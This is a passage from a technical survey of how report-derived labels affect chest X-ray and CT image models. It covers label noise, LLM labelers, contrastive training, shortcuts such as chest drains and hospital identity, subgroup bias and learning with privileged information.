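Reports in the CheXpert test set leave out two thirds of the enlarged hearts that readers of the images see. The noise calculation suggests that a model trained on such labels could miss a smaller share, because errors that can't be predicted from the image average out over many films. To test this, researchers need to score the report labels and the model on the same studies against a reference that comes from neither, such as radiologists' readings of the images.

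Report labels are either yes or no, so they have one sensitivity and one false-positive rate, which can be plotted as a single point. The model outputs a score, and each cutoff on that score gives a different pair of rates, so the model's pairs form a curve. If the labels' point lies below the curve, then at some cutoff the model finds more of the true cases than the labels do, with the same number of false alarms.

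### The 500 CheXpert studies

Irvin and colleagues plotted the image model and the report labels on their test set, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the reference. They scored the report labels twice, counting every uncertain label as wrong for a pessimistic score and as right for an optimistic one. The pessimistic point lay below the model's curve for all five findings they tested. The optimistic point lay above the curve only for atelectasis, and on or below it for enlarged heart, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion.

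The optimistic score strongly favors the labels because it counts uncertain labels as correct. About 16 percent of studies in the training set have an uncertain label for atelectasis. If the test set is similar, the score automatically counts about that share of the atelectasis labels as correct. Atelectasis was also the model's weakest finding, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.97 for effusion and at least 0.90 for the others.

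These points came from the CheXpert labeler, which sometimes misreads a report. Jain and colleagues published counts for the same 500 studies that allow a rough comparison with a radiologist's reading of the reports. For an enlarged heart, the radiologist identified 50 of the 151 positive films from the reports (sensitivity 0.33) and wrongly marked 15 of the 349 others (false-positive rate 0.04). A model with an AUROC of 0.90 would have a sensitivity of about 0.54 at the same false-positive rate, if the scores of positive and negative films follow bell curves of equal width. So the model probably found more enlarged hearts than even a perfect reading of the report Impressions would have.

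The reference favors the model, though, because the five radiologists saw only the image, as the model did. When the reporting radiologist used extra knowledge of the patient to correctly report a finding that the five couldn't see, the comparison counts the report label as wrong.

For pleural effusion, correcting errors in the image readers' reference could reverse the comparison between the model and its labels. Measured against the image readers, the radiologist's labels from the reports have a sensitivity of 0.89 and a false-positive rate of 0.16. A model with an AUROC of 0.97 would reach a sensitivity of about 0.95 at that rate. But 65 effusions appear only in the reports. If 33 of them were real and the model could detect half of those, the labels would have a sensitivity of 0.92 and a false-positive rate of 0.09 against a corrected reference. The model would then be less accurate than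 the labels, with a sensitivity of only about 0.81 at the same false-positive rate.

Image labels also influenced the model, because Irvin and colleagues chose its uncertainty policies and saved versions by their scores on the 200 studies that radiologists had labeled. Three of those radiologists were also among the five who set the reference for the test, so the choices may have suited their reading habits. This influence is much weaker than training on their labels would be, but it means the model did not learn from reports alone.

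Three other radiologists read the test images as a benchmark, also without the history. The model did better than all three on enlarged heart, edema and effusion, but worse than all three on atelectasis. Irvin and colleagues did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and they acknowledge that radiologists read films less accurately without the history and earlier examinations. The results support the narrow conclusion that, for most of these findings, the model predicted what radiologists see on a film better than its training labels did.

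### Whether better labels make better image models

If a model can outperform its labels, improving the labels might not be worth the effort. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* by training the same type of network on the CheXpert images with labels from three programs: the rule-based CheXpert labeler, CheXbert, and VisualCheXbert, which predicts what radiologists would see on the image. For each of the first two, they trained one network under the zeros policy and another under the ones policy.

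They scored the labels and the image models against the image readings of the 500 test studies. Each cell gives the F1 of the labels, followed by the AUROC of the image model trained with that labeler:

| Finding | CheXpert labeler, zeros | CheXpert labeler, ones | VisualCheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.51 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.84 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.83 |
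| Edema | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.53 / 0.91 | 0.54 / 0.89 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.65 / 0.92 | 0.65 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.90 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.10 / 0.69 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.73 / 0.85 |
| Lung opacity | 0.69 / 0.90 | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.91 |
| Support devices | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| No finding | 0.39 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.92 |
| Average | 0.48 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.88 |

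The image model trained on VisualCheXbert's labels had a significantly higher average AUROC, 0.88 compared with 0.84 for the best alternative labels. But two of the eight findings, atelectasis and enlarged cardiomediastinum, account for 0.30 of the 0.32 total gain in AUROC over the CheXpert labeler with zeros. For the other six, the changes range from −0.02 to 0.03.

Labels for some of those six improved a lot. For an enlarged heart, the labels' F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.62, but the image model's AUROC rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. This would be expected if the old labels' errors were mostly missed cases and the image didn't predict which cases were missed, because such errors leave the model's ranking intact.

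The AUROC of 0.30 for enlarged cardiomediastinum is far below 0.5, so the model tended to rank films with a normal outline above films with a wide one. Random errors alone can't cause this. Radiologists who see a clearly enlarged heart may write about the heart without mentioning the wider outline, so the labeler leaves that category blank and the film counts as negative. A phrase like "stable" gets an uncertain label, which the ones policy turns into a positive. Many of the clearest cases would then be labeled negative and many unremarkable films positive. The paper doesn't investigate the cause, but the result shows that training on labels with a higher F1 (0.20 against 0.10) can still produce a much worse model.

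CheXbert labels reports more accurately than the CheXpert labeler, but its labels agreed no better with the image readings, and the best image model trained on them also averaged 0.84. This is presumably because most of the remaining disagreement was between the reports and the images.

Part of VisualCheXbert's advantage on atelectasis could be chance. With zeros, the CheXpert labeler and CheXbert both have an F1 of 0.30 for that finding, yet the image models trained on their labels score 0.70 and 0.76. VisualCheXbert's last step also learned from image labels for the same 500 studies, so the test readers' conventions could have influenced the training labels.

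A more accurate report labeler helps the image model when the original labeler is inaccurate. In the 2023 study *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning*, a rule-based labeler had an F1 of only 0.51 for detecting negation, compared with 0.89 for a trained one. The image model for pneumothorax reached an AUROC of 0.858 with labels from the rule-based labeler and 0.939 with labels from the trained one. Manual labels gave 0.934, about the same as the trained labeler's result.

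In *German CheXpert Chest X-ray Radiology Report Labeler* (2023), the labels for pneumothorax had a sensitivity and specificity of over 99 percent, but the image model trained on them still did worse than one trained on manual labels. The paper suggests that the cause was counting uncertain labels as positive. Even with a specificity of 99 percent, many positive labels for a rare finding can be false. If 5 percent of films show a pneumothorax, about one positive label in six would be false.

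### Labels from language models

An inexpensive language model can also produce usable training labels. In the 2025 study *Automated Labelling of Radiology Reports with LLMs*, Al Mohamad, Donle and colleagues used Mixtral, an open-weight model, to decide whether German reports described an ankle fracture. After trying 31 prompts, they reached 92 percent accuracy on test reports. They then labeled 15,896 X-ray images and trained an image model, which reached 89.5 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.926. Leaving out the reports that radiologists had checked by hand hardly changed its performance.

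This shows that the labels were good enough to train a fracture detector, but not whether the detector was more accurate than the labels. The 92 percent measures how well Mixtral read reports, while the detector's 89.5 percent comes from a set of images with an artificially high share of fractures. Comparing the labels with the detector would require scoring both against radiologists' readings of the test images. The account also doesn't mention a second detector trained on hand labels, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost by using automatic ones.

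High accuracy in labeling reports doesn't guarantee a good image model. In the study by Kreutzer and colleagues, GPT-4o got 98.6 percent of all test labels right, but the image models for elbows had a mean AUROC of only 0.80. Most of those labels were easy negatives, and GPT-4o filled in the whole template correctly for only 74 percent of the elbow reports at the first hospital. The elbow models also had only about 2,400 examinations to train on.

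With larger collections, image models trained on language-model labels do about as well as those trained on other labels. In *More performant and scalable*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 50,000 CT reports for about three dollars, and the image models trained on these labels performed about as well as those trained on labels from specialized BERT programs. In *GreenRFM*, which builds on that work, an image model trained on language-model labels reached an AUROC of 0.874 on the Merlin abdominal CT test set, compared with 0.858 for the same model trained on curated labels.

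GreenRFM also corrupted the labels on purpose. Counting every uncertain label as negative lowered the AUROC only from 0.856 to 0.828. Flipping 40 percent of labels at random lowered it to 0.529, barely better than guessing. In theory, a 40 percent error rate still preserves the ranking of cases, but the model would need about 25 times as many cases to learn it equally well. Flipping all the labels gave 0.135, close to the 0.144 (1 minus 0.856) expected if the model had learned the opposite of every answer.

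### Test labels that also come from reports

A test with labels from reports can't show that a model has improved on the reports. It counts every such improvement as an error.

Suppose a test set has 100 films with an enlarged heart and 100 without, and half of each group come from intensive care. Reports mention 45 of the 50 enlarged hearts in outpatients but only 15 of the 50 in intensive care, and never mention an enlarged heart that isn't there. Now compare a model that finds every enlarged heart with one that finds only those in outpatients:

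| Model | Accuracy against the images | Accuracy against the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Finds all 100 enlarged hearts | 100% | 80% |
| Finds only the 50 in outpatients | 75% | 90% |

The perfect model scores lower because 40 of its correct detections count as false alarms under the report labels. A team that used those labels to choose between the models would pick the one that misses every enlarged heart in intensive care.

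Misread reports add another bias. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 cases with language-model labels whose sensitivity and specificity were between 90 and 100 percent. They then scored an image model, whose true accuracy they knew, against these labels.

They found that label errors matter most when they affect the rarer class. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 cases have the disease, and the labeler finds all of them but has a specificity of 90 percent. It then also labels 900 of the 9,000 healthy cases positive. A perfect image model calls those 900 negative, so it matches only 1,000 of the 1,900 positive labels, and its sensitivity appears to be 53 percent. The paper's abstract attributes this result to a specificity of 95 percent, but its results section gives 90 percent, the figure that fits the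 arithmetic. With 95 percent, the apparent sensitivity would be 69 percent, still far below the model's true sensitivity of 100 percent.

When 90 percent of cases have the disease, however, a labeler that misses a tenth of those cases makes a perfect model's specificity appear to be 53 percent. Since most findings in radiology are rare, Chavoshi and colleagues recommend prompts that avoid false positives, even at the risk of missing more true cases.

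In the random trials, the labeler and the image model made errors independently, and the measured performance was usually too low. A model trained on report labels could share errors with the test labels, which can make its score too high. For example, a test set might have 10,000 cases with a prevalence of 10 percent, labels with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and an image model with a true sensitivity of 80 percent and the same specificity. The labels mark 1,350 cases as positive. If the errors are independent, the model also marks about 743 of these as positive, so its sensitivity appears to be 55 percent. If the errors overlap as much as possible, it marks 1,250 of them as positive, and its sensitivity appears to be 93 percent. The measured sensitivity could therefore be well below or well above the true value, and we can't tell which from the report-derived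 test.

A model that seems to adapt to a new hospital may partly be adapting to how that hospital reports disease. In GreenRFM, Chinese radiologists reread scans that CT-RATE labels as positive for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest). By local practice, only 33.9 percent had a hernia worth reporting. In a separate experiment on abdominal scans from the researchers' own hospital, a model trained elsewhere had an AUROC of 0.705. Adjusting it for differences in the images raised this to 0.714, while training a new final layer on local labels raised it to 0.768, and retraining the whole network raised it to 0.821. GreenRFM concludes that local thresholds and definitions explain more of the gap than scanners do. A hospital may want a model that follows its conventions, but this kind of improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the model detects disease better.

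### Learning from the whole report

Extracting labels discards most of what a radiologist writes. Contrastive image–text training instead uses the whole report, or a section of it, without a list of findings. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each text. For a batch of $B$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. The penalty for image $i$ is

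$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

The training penalty for each image is small when the image is much more similar to its own report than to the other reports in the batch, and a corresponding penalty compares each report with the images. To detect consolidation on a new film, the user measures the film's similarity to the phrases "consolidation" and "no consolidation" and converts the two similarities into a probability.

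Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, trained CheXzero this way on the images and reports of MIMIC-CXR. Its AUROC averaged 0.889 over the five main findings of the CheXpert test set, which has image labels. A standard network trained on extracted labels scored 0.902, and the best such model scored 0.931. CheXzero came close without training on Stanford films. It did use some labels indirectly, because Tiu and colleagues averaged ten saved versions chosen by their scores on labeled validation images. The best single version scored 0.878.

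CheXzero's advantage is that it can look for findings nobody listed in advance. On PadChest, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 for 38 of 57 findings. For atelectasis, consolidation and edema, it did slightly better than a network trained on PadChest's own labels, but it did much worse for pneumothorax (0.766 against 0.873).

*Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness of matching to the formula. Many radiology reports have nearly the same content. The sentence "no pleural effusion" is true of any film that shows no effusion, whichever patient the sentence came from, but the penalty pushes the film away from every copy of that sentence except the one in its own report.

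Suppose 64 of the 128 texts in a batch are true of an image. A model that identifies the findings perfectly, but nothing else, can only divide its probability equally among those 64, so its penalty is $\log 64$, or 4.16. Guessing among all 128 gives 4.85. To get below 4.16, the model has to recognize something that links the image to its own report, such as a marker on the film or a radiologist's choice of words. Training rewards recognizing these links even though they are useless for detecting disease.

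Gao and colleagues observed the expected pattern on MIMIC-CXR. The model's ability to detect findings rose, peaked below the level of a classifier that used the same network but was trained on labels, and then fell while the training penalty continued to improve. After the peak, the model's attention shifted from the heart to markers and devices, and its accuracy at locating an enlarged heart dropped from 0.394 to 0.213. Training with batches of 1,024 failed almost completely. The same failures occurred with artificial images of cubes, spheres and cylinders whose descriptions overlapped in the same way, so the cause isn't specific to medical images or language.

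The proposed remedy, CorLIP, uses extracted labels again. A program extracts the findings from each report before training, and the training target counts a text as a match for any image whose findings agree with it. This largely removed the late decline and made batches of up to 2,048 usable. But CorLIP takes each image's findings from that image's own report, so it can still learn errors from a mistaken report.

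GreenRFM compares training with and without extracted labels, using the same data and network. On CT-RATE, matching alone gave an AUROC of 0.806. Training the image network on extracted labels before matching raised it by 0.032, and using labels for the text network and during matching added another 0.010, for a final 0.848. CT-RATE's labels come from reports, so these scores may partly measure how well each model predicts what reports mention. Still, the labels also raised the mean AUROC from 0.77 to about 0.90 on 15 rarer findings that were not among the 18 training labels.

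When the researchers searched for scans using descriptions outside the label list, the model trained with labels was better at finding changes over time and anatomical locations, but the model trained by matching alone was better at finding texture, surgical changes and severity. For severity, a quarter of the matching-only model's top five results were correct, compared with none of the labeled model's. A label that records only whether an effusion is present gives the same target for a small effusion as for a large one.

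## What the model learns when the report relies on information outside the image

A radiologist who writes "trace residual effusion" may be relying on last week's film. The image model gets the label without that film, so it learns whatever in the present image predicts the label. If $u$ stands for what the radiologist knew from elsewhere, a well-trained network's output is

$$P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x) = \sum_u P(\tilde{y}=1 \mid x, u)\,P(u \mid x)$$

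The network can't see $u$, but the last factor shows that the image may contain clues to it.

Suppose 1,000 films show no fluid, but 100 of them have reports that mention residual fluid based on an earlier film. If those 100 look like the rest, the network gives every film a 0.10 probability of fluid. The missing information acts as ordinary noise, and films with obvious fluid still rank far higher. Now suppose 200 of the 1,000 films show a catheter, and 90 of the 100 reports of residual fluid belong to them. The network then learns to use the catheter as a sign of fluid, giving 0.45 to films with a catheter and about 0.01 to the others.

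The network can also learn a reporting habit, as in the reversed ranking of enlarged hearts in intensive care. Correct labels would prevent this, but the network could still learn to detect a feature that accompanies the disease instead of the disease itself.

The labels in MURA, a collection of bone X-rays, probably reflect radiologists' reporting habits. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, compared these labels with a radiologist's review of the images. The labels marked 92 percent of fractures as abnormal but only 60 percent of cases of degenerative joint disease, which radiologists often consider too unimportant to mention. A network trained on the labels had an AUROC of 0.76 for degenerative disease and 0.98 for metal hardware. Degenerative changes are also harder to see,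 so reporting habits may explain only part of the gap.

### Chest drains

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network trained on the text-mined labels of ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the pneumothoraces the network had missed and noticed that many of those patients had no drain. The radiologist then marked which pneumothorax films in the test set showed a drain.

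The network's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. Its positive predictions were right 90 percent of the time in the first group and 60 percent in the second. Because a drain is a treatment, a model meant to find emergencies would do worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the share of pneumothoraces with a drain at 80 percent. If they compared both groups with the same negative films, that share would give an overall AUROC of 0.91. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 63 percent, based on later drain labels for the same test set, which would give 0.88. The overall score may therefore have hidden somewhat less of the problem than the 80 percent figure suggests, but the gap between the groups is the same.

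The gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because a pneumothorax that needs a drain may also be larger and easier to see. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested this more directly. They trained a network on CheXpert films chosen so that 75 percent of the pneumothoraces had a drain and 75 percent of the other films had none. Its AUROC for distinguishing untreated pneumothoraces from films with a drain but no pneumothorax was 0.23, meaning it usually gave the films without pneumothorax the higher score. Its AUROC was 0.995 when the films with pneumothorax had a drain and the films without it had none. With only 25 test films for each combination, the exact values are uncertain, but 0.23 is too far below 0.5 to be chance.

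The shortcut also appears when the labels don't come from reports. Kina and Petersen repeated the experiment on SIIM-ACR, a collection with outlines of each pneumothorax, and counted a film as positive if it had an outline. The network scored 0.991 when drain and disease went together and 0.496 when they didn't. Saab, Hooper and colleagues found much the same in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*. Training on yes-or-no labels gave an AUROC of 0.46 on a measure of performance without the shortcut, compared with 0.72 for boxes around the pneumothorax and 0.82 for full outlines.

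A model can match a correct positive label by detecting the chest drain instead of the air. Radiologists often give the location of the pneumothorax, but labeling rules that output only "pneumothorax: 1" discard it. In this case, the report labels failed to prevent the shortcut but did not cause it.

### Drains and newer models

Large pretrained networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Kina and Petersen trained small classifiers on top of two of them, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, without changing the networks. The classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.90 when drain and disease went together. These fell to 0.57 and 0.64 when they didn't, which is still much better than 0.23.

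*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained to match images with text, including CheXzero. Five detected pneumothorax better when the patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, isn't reassuring, because its AUROC for pneumothorax on MIMIC-CXR was only 0.45, and guessing would score 0.5. Training on whole reports evidently doesn't prevent models from using drains as a shortcut, even though a report may mention both the pneumothorax and the drain.

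Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap for MedCLIP, one of the same six models. A classifier trained on its image features had an AUROC of 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without. But they seem to have compared positives with negatives within each group. A model that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups, so a small gap on this test doesn't rule out the shortcut.

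Their drain labels are also doubtful. For films without a pneumothorax, the labels came from an automatic detector, which found drains on 46 percent of them. That seems far too many, since a pneumothorax is the main reason for a drain. The detector also missed drains in three of five films that Pedersen and colleagues inspected.

Drains are probably only one of many such cues. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that edits a normal chest X-ray to add a single finding. In every model tested, this also changed the predictions for other findings. For example, adding edema changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The editing program may have caused some of these changes by adding more to the image than the requested finding.

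### Recognizing the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on films from the NIH and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and also tested them on films from Indiana. The labels were positive for pneumonia on 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2 percent of the NIH films and 1.0 percent of the Indiana films.

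A network trained to detect pneumonia on both large collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films separately. The combined score is higher because, in nearly three quarters of the test set's positive-negative pairs, the positive film is from Mount Sinai and the negative one is from the NIH. Ranking the films by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

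Networks can easily detect where an X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the hospital. Another network perfectly separated X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards. The two settings used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so even a model trained and used at a single hospital could rely on the department to predict pneumonia.

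To isolate the effect of prevalence, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent, and varied only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
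| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals differed, the better the network scored on new films from the same two hospitals. It seems to have become worse at finding pneumonia in films from Indiana, but only 39 of those were positive, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Pooling hospitals wasn't harmful overall, since the network trained on all the original data scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks trained on one hospital each.

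Report labels probably caused part of this failure. Zech and colleagues' text model for Mount Sinai counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist explicitly mentioned it as possible, while the NIH labels were stricter. A network could therefore improve its score by learning which hospital's labels counted possible pneumonia as disease. But most Mount Sinai films were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and these patients really are more likely to have pneumonia. Using one labeling standard for all the hospitals would have narrowed the difference in prevalence without removing it, and the constructed training sets show that a network can exploit such a difference whatever its cause.

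### Sick patients labeled healthy

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often networks answered "no finding" for patients whose labels included a disease. On MIMIC-CXR, this happened more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured through Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Women and younger patients also had higher rates on CheXpert. On the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had higher rates, although the estimate for the oldest group used only 37 films labeled "no finding".

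The same groups had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would raise the rates of both false alarms and missed diagnoses, so the networks must be selectively labeling these patients healthy.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that differences in prevalence can produce the same pattern. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7 to 9 percent of women over 40 and 14 to 21 percent of younger women, depending on race. Networks can tell such groups apart. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Kazerooni (2020) predicted sex from the X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96 and age with an AUROC above 0.90. If a network learns that young women are more often healthy, it will give a young woman a lower disease score for the same visible signs. With the same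 cutoff for everyone, it misses more sick young women and raises fewer false alarms about healthy ones.

The test labels also came from reports, so a network that repeats the reports' omissions can score better than one that corrects them. Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that such a test can't establish whether a network is biased.

We therefore can't tell how much of the measured difference came from the report labels. They could contribute if doctors overlook disease more often in some groups, or if the labeler misreads those groups' reports more often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues say nobody had checked the labeler for this. Labels made from the images would avoid the labeler's errors, but the readers could share the doctors' biases, and the differences in prevalence would remain.

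Newer models also show differences between patient groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that the rate of wrong "no finding" answers differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Sourget and colleagues found larger gaps by age than by sex or race in their six models. Both studies used MIMIC-CXR, whose labels come from reports, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objection applies to them too.

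### Dropping comparisons or adding the earlier film

A labeling rule could abstain whenever a report compares the film with an earlier one. Pedersen and colleagues did something similar when they removed PadChest films labeled "Unchanged", but they didn't train a second model with those films included, so the benefit of removing them is unknown.

Dropping comparisons could also introduce a bias. Suppose 40 of 100 follow-up films have reports describing a "decreased effusion", and the fluid is still visible on 25 of those films. Another 10 reports describe a new, visible effusion, and the other 50 correctly report none. Fluid is then visible on 35 percent of the films, but 50 percent are labeled positive. Dropping the 40 comparisons leaves 10 positives among 60 films, or 17 percent. If tubes or wires identify follow-up patients, a network that had overestimated their risk of an effusion would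 now underestimate it. Having radiologists look at some of the 40 films would be safer than dropping them all.

Giving the network the earlier film makes part of $u$ visible, so it could learn what "decreased" refers to. It could also learn to carry old diagnoses forward, which Jain and colleagues found radiologists do. That would improve its agreement with reports even when the fluid has gone. The hospital would also need the earlier film each time it used the model, and it won't have one for a new patient.

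There is only indirect evidence on whether including a patient's earlier films helps. BioViL-T, a successor to the image–text model BioViL, was trained on sequences of a patient's films. In Sourget and colleagues' tests, its mean AUROC over six findings was 0.67, compared with 0.63 for BioViL. It was better on effusion (0.79 against 0.69), consolidation and pneumonia, but worse on pneumothorax, atelectasis and enlarged heart. These tests gave the models one image at a time, so they don't measure how much an earlier film would help when the model is used.

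### Auditing subgroups and correcting the scores

An audit has to find the right groups first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the errors and a program cluster the positive films by the network's internal features. For pneumothorax, 17 percent of films in a cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84 percent in a cluster with few. Clustering found no useful division in MURA, so an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe.

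Language models may reduce the work needed for the search. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations (2026)* selects the 120 image features that best separate films with and without a pneumothorax, then asks a language model which ones look like something other than evidence of the disease. This requires no drain labels, though a person would still need to check the answers.

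Once a team knows about a shortcut, it can sometimes correct the scores without retraining the network. Suppose 75 percent of training films with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 25 percent of those without. The odds of disease are then 3 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 3 in the second. Kina and Petersen's correction fits a separate adjustment for each group, as if half of each had the disease. A simplified version divides the odds by 3 for films with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for films without. A film with a drain and a score of 0.6 goes from odds of 1.5 to 0.5, for a corrected score of 0.33. A film without a drain and with a score of 0.4 goes from odds of 0.67 to 2, for a corrected score of 0.67, so it now ranks above the film with a drain.

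The correction raised the AUROC on the difficult CheXpert films from 0.23 to 0.73, so the network had learned something about the disease itself. On the easy films, the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. A team that judged the correction by an ordinary test set, where drains and disease go together, might reject it. The correction also requires knowing whether each new film shows a drain. Kina and Petersen kept only CheXpert films on which their drain detector was confident, so the correction would probably work less well across all of a hospital's films.

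If the labels are wrong more often in some groups, no adjustment based on those labels can fix them. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabeling the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one. A small sample can be enough to measure the problem, but a random one would waste most of the radiologists' time. In the NIH training data used by Pedersen and colleagues, 3.1 percent of films are positive for pneumothorax, so 200 random films would include about six positives, of which perhaps two would have no drain. Choosing 50 films from each combination of drain and report label would give a far better estimate for the same work. Radiologists could also read each film alone and then beside the patient's earlier film, to find out which labels depend on the earlier film, which the model never receives.

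## Supervisors that see more than the model they train

An image model trained on labels taken from reports never receives the reports themselves as input. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) describes a general form of this setup. Each training case has an ordinary input $x$, a label $y$, and privileged information $x^*$, which a teacher provides during training but which is unavailable when the model is used. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides based on that paper, gives a medical example: $x$ is a patient's current symptoms, $x^*$ is how the symptoms develop over the next three months, and $y$ is the outcome of treatment after a year. Records of past patients contain all three, but only $x$ is known for a new patient.

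Report supervision fits this framework, except that the label $y$ also has to come from the report. Vapnik and Vashist assume that the training labels already exist and use $x^*$ to learn from them faster, whereas in cross-modal weak supervision nobody has written the labels down.

### Learning faster with a teacher

Their method, SVM+, builds on the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. If no boundary separates the training cases perfectly, the machine gives each badly placed case a "slack", a measure of how far it lies on the wrong side. SVM+ estimates the slacks from $x^*$. For example, if an oncologist's report describes a biopsy as borderline, SVM+ can give that case a large slack instead of bending the boundary to fit it.

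If the slacks were known, the problem would be as easy as one with a perfect boundary, and the bound on the error would shrink as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 1,000 cases could give as tight a bound as a million. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, set out conditions under which a related method learns much faster. This benefit is also possible without a teacher. Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2014), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, argue that with plenty of validation data, a machine that learns a weight for each training case can outperform SVM+.

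Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, extended the idea to any kind of model and called it generalized distillation. They first train a teacher to predict $y$ from $x^*$. They then turn the teacher's raw score $t(x^*)$ into a soft label $s$ and train the student $f$ on both labels:

$$\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(x_i), s_i\big)\Big], \qquad s_i = \sigma\big(t(x_i^*)/T\big)$$

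The temperature $T$ controls how soft the label is. A raw score of 4 gives a soft label of 0.98 at $T=1$ and 0.73 at $T=4$. The imitation parameter $\lambda$ divides the weight between the teacher and the true label. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a true label of 1 and a soft label of 0.73 act like a single target of 0.87. With $\lambda = 1$, the true label is ignored. Data programming trains an image model this way, with the label model as the teacher.

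Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue for faster learning by adding up assumed rates. They suppose that the student alone would learn at the slow rate, while the teacher learns at the fast rate because $x^*$ is a better description of the case. If the student's error relative to the teacher shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$, having a teacher helps when

$$\frac{|F_s| + |F_t|}{n^{\alpha}} + \varepsilon_l + \varepsilon_t \;\le\; \frac{|F_s|}{\sqrt{n}} + \varepsilon_s$$

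leaving out constants. $|F_s|$ and $|F_t|$ measure how flexible the student and teacher are, $\varepsilon_s$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are the errors that each would keep with unlimited data, and $\varepsilon_l$ is how badly the best possible student matches the teacher. The inequality favors a simple teacher with small remaining errors and an $\alpha$ above one half. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect such an $\alpha$ to be common, since a soft label carries more information than a yes or no, but they don't prove it. For reports, the important term is $\varepsilon_l$. It stays large if the teacher relies on an earlier film, however many cases the student gets.

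Their simulations show the effect of that term. Each used 200 training cases with 50 features, and the table gives test accuracy in percent.

| What the teacher has | Student alone | Student with teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case's exact distance from the boundary, when the labels are noisy | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| The three features that matter, the same in every case | 89 | 97 | 98 |
| The features without the noise that the student gets | 68 | 70 | 90 |
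| Three features that matter, different in every case | 55 | 56 | 96 |

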